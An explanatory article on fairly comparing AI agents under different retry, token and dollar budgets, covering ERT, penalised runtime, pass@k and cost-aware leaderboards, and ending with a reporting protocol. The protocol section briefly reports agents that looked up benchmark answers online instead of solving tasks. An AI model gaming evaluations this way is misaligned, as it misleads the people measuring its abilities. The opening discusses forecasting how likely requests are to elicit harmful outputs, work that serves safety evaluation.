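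Another approach is to extrapolate from behaviour that is rare but measurable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies the chance that each of many requests will make a model produce a harmful output. Even when no request in a small test produces a harmful output, some have a higher chance of doing so than others. The paper uses the ten highest chances to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of requests.

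They found that the logarithm of the highest chances roughly follows a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the best request in a hundred has a chance of $10^{-5}$ and the best in a thousand has a chance of $10^{-4}$. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same fifth with each further tenfold increase in requests, so it predicts $10^{-3.2}$ for the best in 10,000 and $10^{-2.56}$, or about 1 in 360, for the best in 100,000.

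When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this measure, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal-type curve to all the requests.

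This works well for short outputs because a language model's own probabilities give the chance of a specific text directly, without thousands of samples. An agent's run can succeed in too many ways to list and depends on how its environment responds, so an evaluator would have to estimate each chance from repeated runs. The forecasts also extend over at most three orders of magnitude and assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Wei and colleagues' agents solved more challenges when they revised their instructions after each failure, so forecasts for users who don't adapt may be too low for an actor who does.

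## How can agents with different retry budgets be compared fairly?

Suppose agent A solves a task in 30% of attempts, always after 1M tokens, and agent B solves it in 60%, always after 10M. With one attempt each and a cap of 10M tokens, B has the higher success rate, 60% to A's 30%. If each agent instead gets 10M tokens in total and may start again after a failure, A has ten attempts and its success rate rises to $1-0.7^{10}\approx 97\%$. B has only one attempt and stays at 60%.

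Now suppose these percentages are benchmark averages, and A always solves the same 30% of the tasks. A then stays at 30% with any retry budget. The table shows the percentage solved when attempts are independent and when each agent always solves the same tasks.

| Total tokens per task | A, independent | A, same tasks | B, independent | B, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
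| 5M | 83% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 10M | 97% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 20M | 99.9% | 30% | 84% | 60% |

McFadyen and colleagues call for comparisons at matched budgets. Matching budgets doesn't specify how each agent may spend its budget, which in this example determines which agent wins at 10M.

### When one curve lies above another

The easiest case is an agent that is ahead at every budget. Hoos and Stützle say that one algorithm dominates another on a problem if

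$$F_1(t) \ge F_2(t)\ \text{for every } t, \quad\text{and}\quad F_1(t) > F_2(t)\ \text{for some } t.$$

Algorithms can be compared fairly by running each at its own best settings. For agents, those settings include the cutoff, because a cutoff that suits one model can ruin another's results.

Dominance on a single task also holds with retries if both agents restart at the same cutoffs and failed attempts use their full allowance. The agent with the higher curve is then at least as likely to have succeeded at every point. This does not always hold for curves pooled across tasks. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first agent has the higher expected success rate after one attempt, but after two attempts the second is ahead, at 75% compared with 60%.

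If two agents' curves cross, neither agent is better overall, and a ranking is valid only at a stated budget. The one-attempt curves of A and B cross at 10M tokens. Restarts can move a crossing or remove it. Hoos and Stützle show two local search algorithms whose curves cross at about 420 steps on the same logic formula. Without restarts, the early leader levels off at a success rate of about 8%. Restarting it every 170 steps keeps it ahead until about 500 steps. In another pair, whose curves cross at about 120 steps, restarting the early leader every 57 steps makes it better overall.

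Dong and Shigida point out that using a mixture of agents can be best when problems differ. If the set of tasks each agent solves doesn't change between attempts, one attempt by A followed by one by B takes at most 11M tokens and solves between 60% and 90% of tasks, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

Small gaps between curves may be noise. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* plots two batches of 1,000 runs of the same algorithm with the same settings, and the curves differ slightly.

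Hoos and Stützle recommend choosing a summary to suit the use. If there is no time limit, the average runtime may be enough. If there is a fixed limit, the relevant measure is the chance of success by that limit. If a solution loses value over time, the comparison requires the whole runtime distribution.

### Expected running time

Researchers who test numerical optimisers usually compare their expected running time (ERT). *COCO* calculates this as the work done in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If attempts are independent and capped at 1M tokens for A and 10M for B, A's ERT is $1/0.3 = 3.3$M tokens and B's is $10/0.6 = 16.7$M. A therefore needs a fifth as many tokens per solve as B, which is more informative than the difference in their scores. ERT also doesn't depend on the number of retries. *COCO* calls its method budget-free because restarts produce more successes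 but also require more work, so they generally leave the assessment unchanged.

ERT depends heavily on when failed attempts stop. If A's failed attempts continue to 10M tokens, the average attempt uses $0.3\times1+0.7\times10=7.3$M, and A's ERT rises to 24.3M. B now looks better, although neither agent's chance of success has changed. *COCO* notes that this dependence is a disadvantage if stopping is a trivial software detail, but an advantage if it is a real part of the method. Evaluators can test agents as their developers supply them or give each agent its best cutoff, but they should report which they chose.

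The agent with the lowest ERT also may not have the best chance of success within a fixed budget. Suppose agent C costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while agent D costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. C is cheaper on average, at $1.00 per solve compared with $1.11. But with a $2 budget, C succeeds 94% of the time and D 99%. Dong and Shigida's measure, $-\ln(1-p)/c$, correctly ranks D higher here. They note that it agrees with cost per solve at low success rates but can disagree at high ones.

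*COCO* doesn't average runtimes over different functions, because the hardest functions would dominate the average, and it recommends the geometric mean if an average is necessary. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few successes. An algorithm that succeeds in four of 15 runs has a finite ERT and one that never succeeds in 15 runs has none, but the difference between their success counts is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

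### Penalised averages

Competitions between logic solvers usually score each solver over many problems, and some runs always hit the time limit. *ParamILS* (2014), a method for tuning solvers automatically, handles these runs with the penalised average runtime (PAR). It counts each failed run as $k$ times the cap $c$:

$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{\sum_{\text{solved}} T_i + k\,c\times(\text{number of failed runs})}{\text{number of runs}}.$$

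Using the median would avoid the need for a penalty, but *ParamILS* found that minimising the median produced settings that timed out on a large minority of problems.

PAR10, the version with $k=10$, is common in research on choosing between algorithms. The choice of $k$ can change which agent scores best. The next table gives scores in millions of tokens, where lower is better. The cap is 10M tokens, and failed attempts run to the cap. In the last column, A may restart every 1M tokens, and its attempts are independent.

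| Penalty | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | A with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-1 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| PAR-2 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| PAR-10 | 70.3 | 46.0 | 5.8 |

A wins on one attempt with no extra penalty, and B wins with a penalty of 2 or 10. The penalty amounts to a price on solving the task. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, consider a user who gains $v$ from a solution and pays $\alpha$ per unit of work. The user's expected profit from a run with cap $c$ is

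$$v\,F(c) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)].$$

If $\alpha=1$, PAR-$k$ ranks agents the same way as this profit with $v=(k-1)c$. PAR-1 therefore gives a solution zero value, which Graham and colleagues call ridiculous. With a 10M cap, PAR-10 gives a solution a value of 90M tokens. In the example, B's single attempt is the better choice if a solution is worth more than 9M tokens.

This also explains why penalised runtime can fall when the cap rises, as Graham and colleagues note. With a 9M cap, B never succeeds and its PAR-10 is 90M. Raising the cap to 10M lowers its PAR-10 to 46M, even though B uses more tokens per attempt.

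They suggest that users choose a value function, which sets what a solution is worth at each time, and rank algorithms by expected value. When they rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition, every value function they tried gave a different top three. When they tuned a solver for one function and scored it by another, it lost up to 37% of the achievable value. Capped runs are enough to estimate expected value, even if the average runtime is infinite. ERT lacks this advantage for agents that never solve some tasks.

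Some rankings stay the same when the penalty for unsolved problems changes. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) tested three methods on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds. The methods solved 89, 175 and 213 problems, and they ranked in the same order under PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10. The gap between them did change, with the worst method's score rising from 3.6 times the best one's under PAR-1 to 5.3 times under PAR-10.

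PAR scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) describes the usual correction for programs that choose an algorithm for each problem, which is to rescale PAR10 so that a perfect chooser scores 0 and the single best algorithm scores 1. The rescaled score then depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison.

### Equal numbers of attempts are not equal budgets

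Agent benchmarks more often report pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Run each task $n$ times, with $n \ge k$, and count the successes $s$. The estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success. With three successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 groups of five contain none, so pass@5 is 92%.

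Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, which would give 83% here, is a biased way to estimate pass@k. Suppose the true success rate is 50% and we estimate pass@2 from two runs. The true pass@2 is 75%. The simple formula gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two successes, and averages 62.5%. The estimator above gives 0%, 100% or 100%, and averages 75%.

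That example also shows why an unbiased estimate can be poor: when $n=k$, the estimate for each task can only be 0% or 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists a reasonably large $n$ relative to $k$ among the method's assumptions, along with independent attempts. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for $k$ up to 100.

Two agents given the same number of attempts $k$ may use very different numbers of tokens. With independent attempts, agent A has a pass@5 of 83% and agent B has 99%, but A uses at most 5M tokens and B up to 50M. At a common budget of 10M tokens, the right comparison is A's pass@10 with B's pass@1. If attempts vary in length, an evaluator can draw recorded runs of the same task in random order until the budget is spent, repeat this many times, and report how often the draw includes a success.

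The best settings also change with the number of attempts. A model's temperature controls how random its choices are. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because varied answers are more useful when only one has to be right. Testing an agent at 100 attempts with settings chosen for a single attempt may understate what it can do.

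Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to select the answer, but only 44.5% when the answer with the highest average probability under the model was selected, so most of the benefit of retries depended on having the tests.

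A user who can't check answers may care more about pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If each of B's attempts at any task has an independent 60% chance of success, its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%. If B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, both are 60%. Khanal and colleagues ran 10 open models three times per task and found that rankings by capability and by reliability differed substantially.

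### Tokens, dollars and elapsed time

Even with a common budget, which agent does better can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or dollars. Suppose A's tokens cost $10 per million and B's cost $1. If attempts are independent, A still uses fewer tokens per solve, but each solve costs $33 with A and $17 with B.

Real prices vary even more. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models whose prices ranged from $0.10 to $15 per million tokens read and from $0.40 to $75 per million written. They also note that providers count tokens differently. Tokens therefore measure work reasonably well for one model, but dollars are the better unit for a buyer choosing between models.

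A dollar figure is only as good as the accounting behind it. Agents reread much of their history at every step, and providers charge less for text they have stored in a cache. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a model call as

$$C = (I-R-W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O,$$

where $I$ is all input tokens, $R$ the part read from the cache, $W$ the part written to it, $O$ the output, and each $p$ the matching price. Suppose an agent reads 5M tokens, 4.5M of them from the cache, at $3 per million for new input and $0.30 for cached input. The input costs $2.85. If the evaluator ignored the cache, it would appear to cost $15.

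A recalculation of the costs of 333 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) showed that the median published cost was right, but some costs were wrong. In the worst case, the published cost was $489.29 instead of $41.76, a factor of 11.7. Judging by the token logs, the software had apparently counted cached tokens twice. The costs of sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 were calculated from an old price list, which made them appear five times as expensive as at the newer prices.

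Measuring by elapsed time changes how retries count again, because independent attempts can run in parallel. If A and B produce tokens at the same speed, ten parallel attempts by A all finish when B is a tenth of the way through its first attempt. Hoos and Stützle show that for exponential runtimes, ten processors cut the time to reach a given chance of success to exactly a tenth. If the solving hazard falls over time, the gain can be more than tenfold. An agent that has to build on its own earlier work can't be parallelized this way, so a comparison by elapsed time should include the number of attempts run in parallel.

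### What cost-aware leaderboards can settle

Several leaderboards now publish cost beside accuracy. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) plots the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no cheaper agent matches or beats in accuracy. HAL's site lists 26,597 runs but has paused adding new models. Arena, which ranks agents based on users' sessions, has added cost per task and a Pareto frontier. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* also plots accuracy against cost.

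A frontier with one point per agent doesn't show the effect of retries. It would include both A, which succeeds 30% of the time with 1M tokens, and B, which succeeds 60% of the time with 10M tokens. If A's attempts are independent and token prices are equal, a buyer with a verifier would do better at every budget by running A repeatedly than by running B.

Many of the accuracy differences on these frontiers are also too small for the benchmarks to detect. Srinivasan and Menzies compared neighbouring agents on the frontiers of seven HAL benchmarks, and in 27 of 35 cases the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On 48 software tasks from SWE-bench, the best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference in score was not statistically significant.

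The test uses only the tasks on which two agents disagree. If all $m$ disagreements favour the same agent, the p-value is $2\times(1/2)^m$, which first falls below 0.05 at $m=6$. The smallest observed gap that can be significant on $n$ tasks is therefore $6/n$, or 12.5 points on 48 tasks. Real agents each solve some tasks that the other misses, so the true gap must be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Failing to detect a difference doesn't mean that the cheaper agent is as good. On the software tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of pairs.

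Five runs of the cheaper agent would cost almost exactly as much as one run of the leader. A buyer with a reliable test suite needs to know whether five attempts per task would beat the leader's one, but the data contain too few repeated runs to show this. Srinivasan and Menzies found only four groups of runs that repeated the same configuration.

They also studied how to choose an agent without testing every candidate fully. Running all 34 software configurations on all 48 tasks cost about $5,400. Successive halving gives each candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half, and repeats. After spending about $354, it chose an agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one 80% of the time. This assumes that the evaluator knows what each run will cost before starting it. The method was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks with that knowledge, but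 cheapest on four without it.

If a buyer plans to retry, successive halving needs a score other than one-attempt accuracy. That score would probably eliminate A in favor of agents like B before anyone had measured how often A succeeds with retries. Ranking agents by success within a fixed dollar budget per task would avoid this, but it requires repeated runs.

Testing agents only on tasks of medium difficulty, where they differ most, saves money but can underestimate the cost of a full run. On the software benchmark, the estimate was about 20% too low, because attempts at the hardest tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for medium ones. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating cost from a separate random sample of tasks.

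### A reporting protocol

Readers need the record of each run to compare agents at a budget the evaluator didn't choose. The table lists what to publish.

| Report | Use |
|---|---|
| Task, and work at the first verified solution, for every run | Gives the success rate at any lower budget |
| How each run ended: solved, wrong answer, gave up, crashed or capped | Separates failures that more time might fix from those it can't |
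| Cap and restart cutoff for each agent, and how the evaluator chose them | Shows whether both agents had equally good settings |
| Type of restart: clean, or with edits or notes kept | Shows whether separate runs can stand in for retries |
| Verifier, its known errors, and whether the agent saw its verdicts | Shows whether a user could recognise a success |
| Runs per task, with dates and model versions | Limits how far anyone can estimate the effect of retries |
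| New input, cached and output tokens, prices, and parallel attempts | Lets others convert between tokens, dollars and time |
| Success curves for one attempt and for restarts, with intervals | Shows dominance, crossings and the value of retrying |

Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a service without notice, so the date of an evaluation matters. They also found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Evaluators should therefore inspect a sample of successful runs, especially when many retries give an agent more chances to find such a shortcut.

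The number of runs depends on which curve matters. For the one-attempt score, more tasks are better than more runs per task. With $N$ tasks, $r$ runs of each, an average success rate $m$ and an intraclass correlation $\rho$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{r}\right)}.$$

For the coding agent discussed earlier, with $m=0.47$ and $\rho=0.77$, five runs on each of 100 tasks give a margin of error of about 9 points, while one run on each of 500 tasks gives about 4 points.

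For the restart curve, the evaluator needs at least as many runs per task as the largest number of attempts on the curve, and preferably twice as many. The agents don't need equal numbers of runs. To compare A and B up to 20M tokens per task, the evaluator could sensibly run A 40 times and B 4 times on each task, using at most 40M tokens per task for each agent.

Running two agents 20 times each on 100 tasks takes 4,000 runs. This would cost roughly $7,400 at the $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues spent (about $40,000 for 21,730 runs), $13,000 at the $3.31 average of the software runs that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed, and $40,000 at the $10 average of AISI's long cyber runs. An evaluator can save money by running every task five times, then doing the remaining 15 runs only on tasks with at least one failure. If a third of the tasks have no failures in the first five runs, this saves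 a quarter of the runs and loses little, since retries can hardly improve results on those tasks.

Running each task twice, as in the earlier check, is enough to tell the two versions of agent A apart. On 100 tasks, at $1.84 per run, this would cost less than $400.
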